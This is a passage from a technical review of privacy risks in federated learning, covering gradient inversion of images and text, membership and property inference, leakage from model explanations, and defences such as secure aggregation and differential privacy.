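They then attacked five modern image classifiers at 224 × 224 pixels, running the attack 30 times on each. The attack recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T, and only partially. Reconstructions from ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T showed faint traces of colour, while those from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 were almost pure noise. Adding a second image to the batch reduced Swin-T's reconstruction to noise as well.

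Three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) also resisted image reconstruction when trained normally. YOLOv8-nano leaked a faint image only when the client computed the gradient in inference mode, which is not normally used for training. In that mode, batch normalisation uses fixed averages instead of the current image's statistics.

To find out why attacks failed, the researchers moved step by step from random noise to the true image. At each step they compared the move towards the image with ten random moves of the same length. For the detectors in training mode, the best random move reduced the mismatch more than the correct one 88% to 97% of the time, so an attacker starting from noise would have had almost nothing to guide it. But the test could not explain the failures on the five classifiers at full resolution, because there the correct move always reduced the mismatch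 most, even for models on which the attack failed.

Another experiment gave the attacker a noisy copy of the true image to start from. On versions of the classifiers adapted to 32 × 32 images, Swin-T and SwinV2-T gave accurate reconstructions from any starting point. With the other three, the reconstructions were only about as good as the starting image. This suggests that their gradients lacked usable information and that a better search would not have helped much.

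These results apply to the tested configurations, not to images in general. Each setting used one target image, and the researchers chose the ImageNet target because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. They note that the small networks and low resolutions common in medical imaging resemble the configurations that did leak. The tests also excluded attackers with a pretrained model of what the client's images look like. An earlier attack of that kind, GradViT, reconstructed 224 × 224 images from vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16, and its developers reported that these leaked more than convolutional networks. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) still treats reconstruction as a serious threat and tests its defence against several attacks, including some that use generative models.

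Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the local weights might expose patient data, and the providers did not extend the project. The model used tabular patient data, so the results for images don't show whether the regulator was too cautious.

### Text and other cases where reconstruction works

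Language models have a weakness that image networks mostly lack. They split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. Because the number of possible tokens is limited, an attacker who can rule out the wrong ones doesn't have to find the right values from scratch.

The server can use the linear-layer leak to rule out wrong tokens. In a batch, each neuron's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. The server doesn't know the proportions and can't recover a single input by division, but every such sum lies in the subspace that the inputs span. If the inputs are (3, −2, 5) and (1, 4, 0), for example, every neuron's gradient lies in one plane through the origin. The inputs for the right tokens lie in that plane too, and those for a wrong token almost certainly don't.

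*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack by an honest-but-curious server. The server adjusts guessed embeddings to bring the signals they produce as close as possible to the subspaces in 15 layers of the model, then picks the nearest real tokens. In models that process text from left to right, each token's signal depends only on the tokens before it, so the attack can recover the text one position at a time.

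The researchers tested the attack on Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. They scored the overlap between recovered and original tokens out of 100. The attack scored 98.8 for a single passage, 99.1 for a batch of four and 92.2 for a batch of eight. With slight noise added to the gradient, it still scored 91.2 for a 128-token passage.

Stronger noise helped, but mainly for larger batches. At a level that barely affected the model's accuracy in a separate training test, the score was 71.1 for one passage and 19.4 for eight. DAGER, an earlier attack that also uses the subspace, fell to zero with any noise at all. (The noise in these tests resembles that of differential privacy but came without a formal guarantee.)

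On a smaller model that reads the whole passage at once, TIGER's score fell from 90.8 for one passage to 60.3 for 16. LAMP never exceeded 23.3 in the same test. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes LAMP as gradient matching combined with random search and help from a second language model. Du and colleagues had concluded that gradient inversion posed only a limited threat to language models. TIGER's results overturn that conclusion, at least for short passages and individual gradients.

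The attack reaches its limit once the batch contains about as many tokens as the layer has dimensions, because the inputs can then span the whole space and the attack can no longer rule anything out. A similar idea can be used outside text. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) uses fully connected layers to derive constraints that other gradient-matching attacks can add to their objective.

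The conflicting findings come mostly from different data and different networks:

| Work | Target | Best result for the attacker | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Photographs, modern classifiers in normal configurations | Part of one image, on one of five models | No pretrained image model to help the attacker |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Images and tables, fully connected first layer | All the images in batches of 128 from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs | Random initial weights |
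| Kalikman and colleagues | Text, Gemma-3-4B | Nearly every token in four short passages | Fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions |

In all these experiments the server also had one client's gradient from one local step, so the successes don't show that a server could reconstruct data from the sum of many clients' updates after long local training. However, reconstruction is a realistic threat for a client that sends single gradients from a language model or, at least at the start of training, from a network whose first layer is fully connected.

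### Membership inference

Membership inference requires much less information than reconstruction, because the attacker already has the record and only needs to learn whether it was used in training. That information can still be sensitive. If a federation trains only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

*DP-FedLoRA* (2025) states the server's problem for a single update as deciding which of two datasets, differing in at most one record, produced it. One approach is to compute the gradient the candidate record would have produced and check whether the update points in a similar direction. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) lists attacks that use such similarities.

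A low loss on a record is another clue that it was in the training data, since training reduces the loss on the records it uses. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.01, while a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.51. A record the model has learned also produces a small gradient. A low loss alone is weak evidence, because an easy record can have one without being in the training data.

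A participant can learn more from a sequence of models than from a single one. If the loss on a patient's record drops sharply whenever hospital B trains and drifts back up in the rounds B misses, that is much stronger evidence that B trained on the record than a single low loss at the end. *United We Defend* (2026) calls attacks on such sequences trajectory-based. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr examined passive and active membership inference in federated learning in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019).

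An attacker can also use membership inference to fill in a missing value. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes an attacker who knows everything about a person except one confidential attribute, such as a diagnosis. The attacker makes a copy of the record for each possible value and tests which copy looks most like a member of the training data. In a related attack, source inference, the attacker knows that a record was used in training and tries to work out which client holds it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that such attacks compare the record's loss under each client's model. If the loss is much lower under hospital B's model than under the others, B probably trained on the record.

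### Property inference

Averaging makes individual records hard to recover, but it can preserve what they have in common. A curious participant can use property inference to learn, for example, whether most of a hospital's patients smoke, even if the model predicts something unrelated to smoking. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to such leaks.

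To infer whether a client's data has some property, an attacker typically trains many models on its own datasets, some with the property and some without. It then trains a classifier to tell the resulting models or updates apart, and applies it to the client's update. The attacker needs no classifier for some language models. If the input embeddings are separate from the output layer, their gradient is zero for every token not in the batch, so the server can see which tokens the client used.

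*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* considers property inference a minor privacy risk because it concerns a whole dataset rather than a particular person. The paper makes an exception for federated clients whose data cover only one or a few people. A phone usually holds one person's data, so a property of the phone's dataset is a fact about its owner.

Hiding who sent an update may not protect a client's privacy. *IntraShuffler* (2026) considers clients that add noise to their updates and send them through a shuffler, which removes the clients' names. The attacker trains a model on similar public data, infers coarse properties of each anonymous update, and tracks a client over time by linking the most similar updates from one round to the next. Clients that add less noise are easier to track.

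### What the server sees and what a client sees

The server is best placed to carry out all of these attacks, because it knows who sent each update and can watch the same client over many rounds. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the server sees only the model before and after local training, not the intermediate steps.

A client sees only the change in the shared model, though *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) notes that such differences in weights can be used in place of gradients. After subtracting its own update, the client is left with an average over all the others. If 50 clients each take one step on a batch of 64, that average covers 3,136 records from 49 clients. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's experiments, the passive attack recovered only 0.7% of ImageNet photographs from a batch of 1,024, so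 a client in a large federation is very unlikely to reconstruct any records this way. In a federation of two, however, it can isolate the other client's update and attack it just as the server would.

Averaging affects membership inference less, because a client can use the shared model to compute the loss on any record. Unlike the server, the client usually learns only that *someone* trained on the record. If every client is a cancer clinic, that may be enough to reveal that a person has cancer. A client that joins every round can also track the record's loss over time, while one that joins once has only a single value.

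Secure aggregation removes most of the server's advantage over clients. A client may even know slightly more than the server about a round it joins, because only the client can subtract its own contribution from the total. But both still have the shared model, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* lists a property-inference attack that works on that model even when secure aggregation is in place.

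## What do explanations add to what a curious participant can learn?

Oksuz and colleagues call what an explanation adds to an attack its marginal leakage, and measure it by comparing the same attack with and without the explanation:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

Here $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the model's prediction, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's other knowledge and $Q$ the number of queries it may send. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that membership inference on brain-wave recordings was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them, so the marginal leakage was 19 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, because an attack that also has a better optimiser or more queries may improve for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

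For a client in a horizontal federation, $K$ includes the shared model. An explanation is a function $\phi(f, x; R)$ of the model $f$, the query record $x$ and any other resources $R$, such as reference records. Its marginal leakage to a client can therefore be positive only if $x$ or $R$ belongs to someone else. An outside user usually doesn't have the model either.

The same explanation can therefore be harmless to share with one person but revealing to another. For example, the model $f = 2a - 3b + 1$ has the input gradient (2, −3) for every record. A client learns nothing about the record from this gradient and nothing new about the model, but an outsider learns the model's weights from a single query. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Milli and colleagues on a small image network, in which an attacker needed 10 gradient queries to build a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with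 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Once outsiders have such a copy, they can do much of what a client could do from the start.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five paths by which an explanation can reach an attacker. They leave out attacks on the gradients exchanged in federated training, because those gradients are not explanations. Still, the five paths are easy to match with the roles in a federation.

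| Path | How the attacker gets the explanation | Who could use it in a federation |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | A prediction service returns it for a record the attacker submits | An outside user; a client rarely needs to |
| Attacker-derived | The attacker computes it | A client or server exactly, from its copy of the model; an outside user approximately, from an imitation |
| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, leaks or loses an explanation of another person's record | A client, server or auditor that sees another client's reports |
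| Privileged access | The attacker uses quantities available only in training or debugging | The server, or the engineers who run the training |
| Released global artifact | Someone publishes a surrogate of the whole model | Anyone, for as long as copies exist |

Secondary disclosure matters most for a client, since the query record belongs to someone else. Hospital B might ask hospital A for a second opinion on a difficult case and send the attributions without the patient's values. Clients might also send attributions to the server so that it can check whether the model relies on sensible features. Secure aggregation would not protect these attributions if clients sent them separately from the updates.

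Such sharing is plausible because a list of attributions looks much less sensitive than a medical record. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, give the examples of companies that pass explanations to an outside provider to check for bias and customers who post theirs on social media. They warn that both groups may underestimate what the attributions reveal.

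A published surrogate is less of a concern if its maker used only the shared model and public data, because any client could build the same one. But Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Naretto and colleagues in which a surrogate leaked more about membership than the model it imitated. If hospital B fits a surrogate to its own patients, other clients may learn something from it that they could not have learned from the shared model.

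### Recovering the record behind an explanation

Suppose a client receives the Shapley attributions for another hospital's patient but not the patient's record. The shared model is again $f = 2a - 3b + 1$, and the other hospital used the baseline record (1, 1). For a linear model, each attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, so the client can solve for the feature:

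$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i^0) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_i = x_i^0 + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

If the attributions are (6, −9), then $a = 1 + 6/2 = 4$ and $b = 1 + (-9)/(-3) = 4$. From the prediction alone, −3, the client could learn only that $2a - 3b = -4$, which is also true of (1, 2) and (7, 6). The client can solve for both values because the explanation gives a separate equation for each feature.

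The client needs no queries to do this, because it already has the weights. An outsider could learn the weights by submitting two records to a service that explains its predictions. The attributions are (−2, 3) for the record (0, 0) and (2, −3) for (2, 2). The attribution for $a$ rises by 4 when $a$ rises by 2, so the weight of $a$ is 2. The attribution crosses zero when $a$ is 1, so the baseline is 1. The same reasoning gives the weight and baseline of $b$. Oksuz and colleagues credit Toma and Kikuchi with showing that recovery is exact for linear regression, provided that the Shapley values are exact.

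A client may not know the baseline, since hospitals can use different reference records. In that case, it learns only that $a$ and $b$ are each 3 above the other hospital's baseline. But it can work out the baseline if it knows both the record and the attributions of a single patient.

In a nonlinear model, a feature's attribution also depends on the other features, so the client cannot solve for the feature values one at a time. It could instead search for a record whose attributions match the reported ones, much as a server searches for an image in gradient matching. Prediction services usually estimate Shapley values by sampling, which adds noise and makes the match less exact.

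Luo and colleagues tested how well an outsider can recover a victim's features under these conditions. Their two attackers both have the victim's Shapley values and access to the service that produced them. The first also has data on similar people. It submits their records, collects the Shapley values and trains a small neural network to convert the values back into records. The second has no data, so it submits random records. For each feature, it finds at least 30 submissions whose Shapley values for that feature are similar to the victim's. If the feature's value varies little among those submissions, the attacker uses the average as its estimate. Otherwise, it makes no estimate for that feature.

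With only 100 queries, the first attacker's estimates were off by an average of 10% of a feature's range. If ages run from 20 to 90, that is an error of seven years. The second attacker recovered about 30% of the features in the hardest cases and 95% in the easiest, with an average error of 14%. The attacks worked on explanations from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and an IBM toolkit.

An error of 10% means little unless we know how well guessing would do. On census data, the first attacker's average error was 7.7%, compared with 19.3% for guesses drawn from similar people's records. The same attack did much worse on other explanation methods, with an error of 15.3% for DeepLIFT and 18.8% for LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. The LIME result is barely better than guessing, although an attack designed for LIME might do better.

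Important features leaked more than unimportant ones. In a synthetic dataset where only three of the 12 features mattered, the first attacker's error was 4% to 6% for those three and 12% to 13% for the rest. Luo and colleagues explain this by comparing how much a feature's Shapley value varies between records, $\sigma_s^2$, with the variance of the sampling noise, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. If both follow a normal distribution, the attribution carries

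$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

bits of information about the feature. If the first variance is 16 times the second, the attribution carries two bits, enough to place someone in one of four equally likely age bands. The leak disappears only when noise accounts for all the variation, and the explanation is then useless.

Luo and colleagues later found an error in the proof of a theorem that had motivated the attack, and withdrew the theorem. In the revised paper, they rely instead on the observation that no two records in their experiments had the same Shapley values, and acknowledge that this may not hold for every model. The correction does not change the attacks or their measured errors.

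These experiments used centrally trained models. A curious client would in some ways have an advantage over either attacker, because it can compute Shapley values for as many records as it likes and use its own patients as the similar people. But a network trained on those patients may be less accurate if they differ greatly from the victim's.

The attacks can target someone whose record was not in the training data. Dropout, a technique that discourages a network from memorising its training records, made the attacks more accurate in most of Luo and colleagues' tests because it smoothed the model. Protecting training records therefore does not protect a patient whose case someone explains later.

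An attacker who wants only one sensitive fact has an easier task. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (2022), Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to infer a person's race or sex from the attributions for that person's record. When the sensitive attribute is itself a model input, one of the attributions belongs to it. For a linear model with sex coded as 0 or 1 and a baseline of 0.5, the sign of that attribution is enough for anyone who knows the weight. Their classifier had to learn such patterns from examples. Its F1 scores for sex, which combine precision and recall, varied with the data and the explanation method:

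| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Credit | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Law | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The census and COMPAS results are strong. The credit results may be no better than guessing, because if 60% of people were of the sex the classifier was meant to detect, assigning that sex to everyone would give an F1 score of 0.75. On the law data, sex was hard to infer from Integrated Gradients but easy from GradientSHAP. Race was easier to infer on the same data, with F1 scores of at least 0.93 for all three methods.

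Oksuz and colleagues note that Duddu and Boutet could infer a sensitive attribute even when it was removed from the model's inputs, because other features correlate with it. The inference worked better with explanations than with predictions alone, and adding predictions to the explanations did not consistently improve it. These models, too, were trained centrally.

Heatmaps can help an attacker reconstruct an image, because they preserve its layout. Oksuz and colleagues describe a network that estimates the original image from a prediction and a heatmap. It did better than a network given only the prediction, and better still with separate heatmaps for several classes.

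### Recognising records used in training

Membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has, so a client can usually compute that record's explanation from the shared model. The experiments are therefore mainly relevant to outside users, and every experiment used centrally trained models.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, based their attack on how much an explanation's values vary across features:

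$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2$$

Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the training records. A small change to such a record barely affects the prediction, so the record's input gradient is small in every feature. The attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the variance of its gradient across features is below some threshold. For example, a gradient of (0.1, −0.1, 0) has a variance of 0.02, which suggests a training record, while (2, −1, −1) has a variance of 6.

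The attack beat guessing on two datasets, shopping histories with 600 features and Texas hospital stays with 6,170. Both models had overfitted, with accuracy falling from 100% on training data to 75% on new data for the shopping model, and from 98% to 52% for the hospital model. The attack did no better than guessing on census records or a second hospital dataset, where the models were about as accurate on new records as on old ones. Overfitting alone was not enough for the attack to work well. A model of CIFAR-100 photographs scored 97% on its training data and 29% on new images, but gradients varied so much from one image to another that their variance was a poor indicator of membership.

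Explanations that average over many altered copies of a record leaked less. The attacks on LIME and on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, never did better than guessing. The evidence for LIME is limited because each explanation took seconds to compute and the researchers could run only small tests. In those tests, even the attack on plain gradients failed on the shopping data, so the LIME attack's failure there shows little. On the Texas data, the gradient attack succeeded and the LIME attack failed, which is better evidence that LIME leaks less.

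Shokri and colleagues also gave an attacker the explanation, the prediction and the loss together. The attacker did no better with all three than with the most informative one alone, and the researchers found no sign that an explanation helped an attacker who already had the loss. A client can compute the loss of any record whose label it knows.

Counterfactuals give an outsider a similar clue without requiring the true label. If training pushes the decision boundary away from a record, the nearest record with a different prediction should be farther away. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) measures the distance $c(x, x')$ from a record to its counterfactual and guesses "member" when the distance is large. A stronger version trains other models on similar data to estimate the usual distance for a record outside the training set. Both versions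 need only one counterfactual per person.

They tested three ways of generating counterfactuals and scored each attack by the chance that it ranked a random member above a random non-member, so a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The highest score was 0.679, on home-equity loan data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, that attack identified 5.1% of members. On census and diabetes data, all scores were between 0.497 and 0.510.

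In the best result, members were *closer* to their counterfactuals, which also contradicted the original reasoning. That test used counterfactuals from a generative model that had learned what realistic records look like. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that such models tend to produce records near their training records. This could matter to a client such as hospital B. If it trains a generator on its own patients, its counterfactuals depend on data that other clients do not have.

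On synthetic data with many features, the stronger distance attack beat attacks that used the loss. The finding that explanations reveal nothing beyond what the loss reveals therefore does not hold for every kind of explanation. A client can still measure the distance itself if the counterfactual method uses only the shared model.

*Please Tell Me More* (2024), by Liu, Wu and colleagues, reports some of the highest scores in this literature. As Oksuz and colleagues describe it, the attack uses an explanation to rank the parts of an image, alters the most or least important ones and records how the model's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, it scored between 0.915 and 0.931 with seven explanation methods, and found 2.2% to 3.7% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members.

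Liu and colleagues then ran the attack without an explanation, dividing the image into segments to choose which parts to alter. This version also did much better than older attacks. Much of the improvement therefore came from querying the model repeatedly with altered images, and the high scores do not measure how much leakage the explanation adds. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparisons that change only the explanation. They also report that in DeepLeak, a study of 15 explanation methods, properties such as sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than the type of method did.

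Average scores can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 1% of training records with certainty and guesses the rest will be right only slightly more than half the time, but the people it identifies have still lost their privacy. Near-random averages on census data are therefore reassuring only if the attack also fails when few false positives are allowed. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' census tests, the attacks found 1.0% to 1.6% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, which is little better than guessing.

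Explanations that show actual training records, however, give a client information it cannot produce from the model. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much the loss on a query record would change if the model had been trained without a particular training record, and the explanation shows the most influential records. Shokri and colleagues found that a training record often appeared in the explanation of its own prediction, which proves that the record was in the training set. An attacker who chose queries carefully could recover almost the entire training set when the data had many features. Unusual records, including those of minorities, were at greater risk because they influenced more predictions.

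Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) also warn in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that such explanations breach privacy when they reveal real records. In a federation, that would expose one client's records to another. Contribution scores also depend on other clients' data or updates, but none of the 25 attacks that Oksuz and colleagues compare uses these scores.

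### Explaining a joint prediction in vertical federation

In vertical federation, part of every query record belongs to another participant. For example, a bank might hold the labels and its customers' ages and incomes, while a fintech company knows the same customers' deposits and how often they shop online. If the bank asks why the model rejected someone, a feature-by-feature explanation will score the fintech company's features as well as the bank's.

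The prediction alone can reveal a good deal. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, consider an honest-but-curious label holder that knows the weights of the whole model. In a logistic regression with $c$ classes, class $k$ has a score $z_k$, which is a weighted sum of all the features, and a probability $v_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Taking logarithms and subtracting removes the shared denominator:

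$$\ln v_k - \ln v_j = z_k - z_j$$

The label holder therefore gets $c - 1$ independent linear equations from the $c$ probabilities. If the other parties hold at most $c - 1$ features, it can normally solve for all of them.

In Luo and colleagues' example, the bank's customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. The model gives three classes probabilities of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. After the bank subtracts the contributions of age and income, two equations remain for the deposit $d$ and the number of purchases $s$:

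$$0.0003\,d + 0.01\,s = 2.434, \qquad -0.0002\,d + 0.03\,s = -1.511$$

The solution is 3.05 purchases and a deposit of 8,012. The true values are 3 and 8,000, and the small errors come from rounding the probabilities.

In experiments, the attack recovered the unknown features exactly when there were few enough of them, such as ten features with 11 classes. When there were too many, it used the solution with the smallest values, which was often still much more accurate than a guess. For more complicated models, the label holder can collect many predictions and train a network to generate plausible values for the missing features. With 40% of the features unknown in a bank's marketing data, this second attack on a logistic regression had a mean squared error of 0.12, against 0.25 for random guesses.

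With a feature-by-feature explanation, the number of classes no longer limits how many feature values a participant can recover. Suppose the model has only two classes, with weights of 0.0005 for deposits and 0.09 for purchases. The prediction gives the bank one equation for two unknowns. If the explanation attributes 1.5 of the score to deposits and 0.18 to purchases, relative to a baseline of 5,000 in deposits and 1 purchase, the bank can calculate each value separately. Deposits are 5,000 + 1.5/0.0005 = 8,000, and the number of purchases is 1 + 0.18/0.09 = 3.

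An explanation can avoid this by reporting all the other party's features as a single group. The bank then sees a score of 1.68 for the company's data and learns only that $0.0005\,d + 0.09\,s = 4.27$. A deposit of 8,000 with three purchases fits, but so does a deposit of 7,820 with four. In this model, the group score has no marginal leakage if the bank knows the baseline score, because attributions add up to the difference between the prediction's score and the baseline's. The bank could subtract its own features' attributions from that difference to get 1.68. However, with only a group score, the bank cannot tell the customer whether deposits or purchases counted against them.

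Grouping protects less in other cases. If the company supplies only one feature, the group's score is that feature's score. With $c$ classes, a group score for each class's $z_k$ gives the bank $c$ equations, one more than the probabilities do. If the model combines features, for example by giving a large deposit more weight for young customers, the attribution for age, the bank's own feature, also depends on the deposit.

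All these calculations assume that the bank knows the company's weights. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *UIFV* that parties in vertical federation usually keep their partial models to themselves, which rules out the equation-solving attack in most systems. The label holder still receives the other parties' embeddings, and Yang and colleagues train a network to reconstruct the original features from them. Any measure of the additional leakage from an explanation therefore has to assume that the attacker already has the embeddings.

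Without the weights, the bank would have to learn how the company's features relate to their attributions. The attackers in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* did this by submitting records they chose. The bank can ask for a prediction about a particular customer but cannot choose that customer's deposit, so it would need some customers whose deposits it already knows, such as those who also have savings accounts with the bank.

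*Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions a cryptographic protocol by Jetchev and Vuille that lets honest-but-curious parties compute Shapley values for groups of decision trees. However, anyone who receives those values can still use them to infer the features.

In 2020, Luo and colleagues suggested hiding the vertical model from the label holder and giving it each feature's contribution instead, but left open whether this would cause new leaks. Two of them, Luo and Xiao, later helped show that Shapley values can reveal a record's features. But that result came from a central service, and even the 2020 experiments used centrally trained models whose weights the researchers gave to the attacker. Yang and colleagues tested their attack in a vertical setting, but on embeddings rather than explanations. The case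 against feature-by-feature explanations in vertical federation therefore rests on the algebra and on results from central models, not on direct measurements of how much more the explanations leak.

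## What can be shown to a curious participant, and at what cost?

Two techniques limit what a curious participant learns. Secure aggregation reveals the total of the clients' messages but not the individual messages. Differential privacy limits how much a total, a model or an explanation can depend on any one person or client. Neither makes it safe to share a detailed explanation of one patient's record.

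### Hiding each message in a total

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that uses random numbers that cancel. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 2, 3 and 7, and want the server to learn only the sum. As before, numbers that reach 1,000 start again from 0. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 410 for A and B, 275 for A and C, and 860 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its number, and the other subtracts it.

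| Hospital | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 410 + 275 | 687 |
| B | 3 − 410 + 860 | 453 |
| C | 7 − 275 − 860 | 872 |

The three messages add up to 2,012, or 12 modulo 1,000. This is the sum of the original values, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so the server learns nothing from it.

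An update is a long list of decimals, so clients first convert it to whole numbers in a fixed range. In the system for hospital brain-wave data in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), these numbers wrap around to 0 at 2³². For federated averaging, each client multiplies its update by its number of records, then masks both the result and the number of records. The server divides the total of the multiplied updates by the total number of records. To avoid exchanging millions of masks, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and expands it into as many masks as it needs. With 1,024 phones and about a million weights, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

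Clients that drop out complicate this. If C disappears before sending anything, the server has only 687 + 453, which becomes 140 instead of 5. A and B could reveal the masks they shared with C, and subtracting those gives 5. But C's message may only be late. If the 872 then arrives, the server can add 275 and 860 to it and recover C's 7.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client add another mask of its own. If C's own mask is 300, C sends 172, and removing the shared masks leaves 307. The other clients will help the server remove either C's shared masks or its own mask, but never both. They can do this even after C drops out, because each client splits its secrets into pieces and distributes them among the others. Against an honest-but-curious server, it is enough to require pieces from more than half the clients to rebuild a secret. Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Practical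 Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, proves a full version of the protocol secure whichever clients drop out and whenever they do, even against servers that cheat.

TU Berlin's *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation* states the guarantee that the server and up to an agreed number of colluding clients learn no more about the other clients' updates than the total reveals. The total can still reveal a lot. In an example from Bonawitz and colleagues, some of a keyboard model's weights change only when someone types a particular word, so the total shows that at least one person typed it, but not who.

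Someone can also infer an individual value by comparing totals. If a fourth hospital joins and the total rises from 12 to 17 while the other counts stay the same, the new hospital's count is 5. Similarly, if clients add up their patients' attributions by secure aggregation, nobody sees a single patient's scores directly, but subtracting one monthly total from the next may reveal the scores of the one patient who joined in between.

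### Limiting what the total reveals

Differential privacy makes such comparisons unreliable by adding randomness. Let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record, or in one client's entire data. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

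A small $\varepsilon$ means that one record or client can barely change the probability of any output, and a tiny $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ that limits this change is about 2.46. An attacker that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can then identify at most about 2.5% of members, whatever its method or other knowledge.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how the two datasets may differ. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, list group privacy among the definition's basic properties, meaning that protection weakens as the protected group grows. A guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one patient becomes 300$\varepsilon$ for a hospital with 300 patients, which is useless unless $\varepsilon$ is very small. A phone's records usually belong to one person, so the natural unit to protect is the whole client.

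The Gaussian mechanism provides this guarantee for a list of numbers. It adds independent, normally distributed noise to each number, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

for $\varepsilon$ below 1. Here $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, the farthest the list can move when one record or client changes.

### The price of a noisy average

Suppose a federation wants to publish its average attribution vector to show which features matter most to the model. Each client computes one vector and, if it is longer than 1, shrinks it to length 1. This is known as clipping, and it stops any client from dominating the average. Replacing one client's vector with another can move the total by at most 2, which happens when the new vector points the opposite way. The average over $n$ clients therefore moves by at most $2/n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and $\delta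 = 0.00001$,

$$\sigma = \frac{2}{n} \times \frac{4.845}{0.9} \approx \frac{10.77}{n}$$

The published average needs noise of about 1.08 per coordinate for ten hospitals and about 0.011 for 1,000 phones. If a model has ten equally important features, each coordinate of a vector of length 1 is about 0.32. The hospitals' noise is more than three times that size, so their average would be useless, while the phones' noise is about 3% of it. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the coordinate's size takes about 340 clients.

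Hospitals can add much less noise if they protect individual patients instead of whole hospitals. If the ten hospitals together average clipped vectors from 10,000 patients, replacing one patient moves the average by at most 2/10,000, and the noise falls to about 0.001. But the average may reveal what is unusual about one hospital's patients as a group, which could matter if the hospitals compete.

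Small groups are harder to report on, even in a large federation. If only 20 of the 1,000 phones belong to speakers of a minority language, a separate average for them needs noise of 0.54. The slides presenting *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, list this larger effect on small groups as one way differential privacy can create or amplify bias.

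Publishing repeatedly also requires more noise. To publish ten monthly averages under the same overall privacy guarantee, the 1,000 phones must increase the noise in each average by a factor of √10, to about 0.034.

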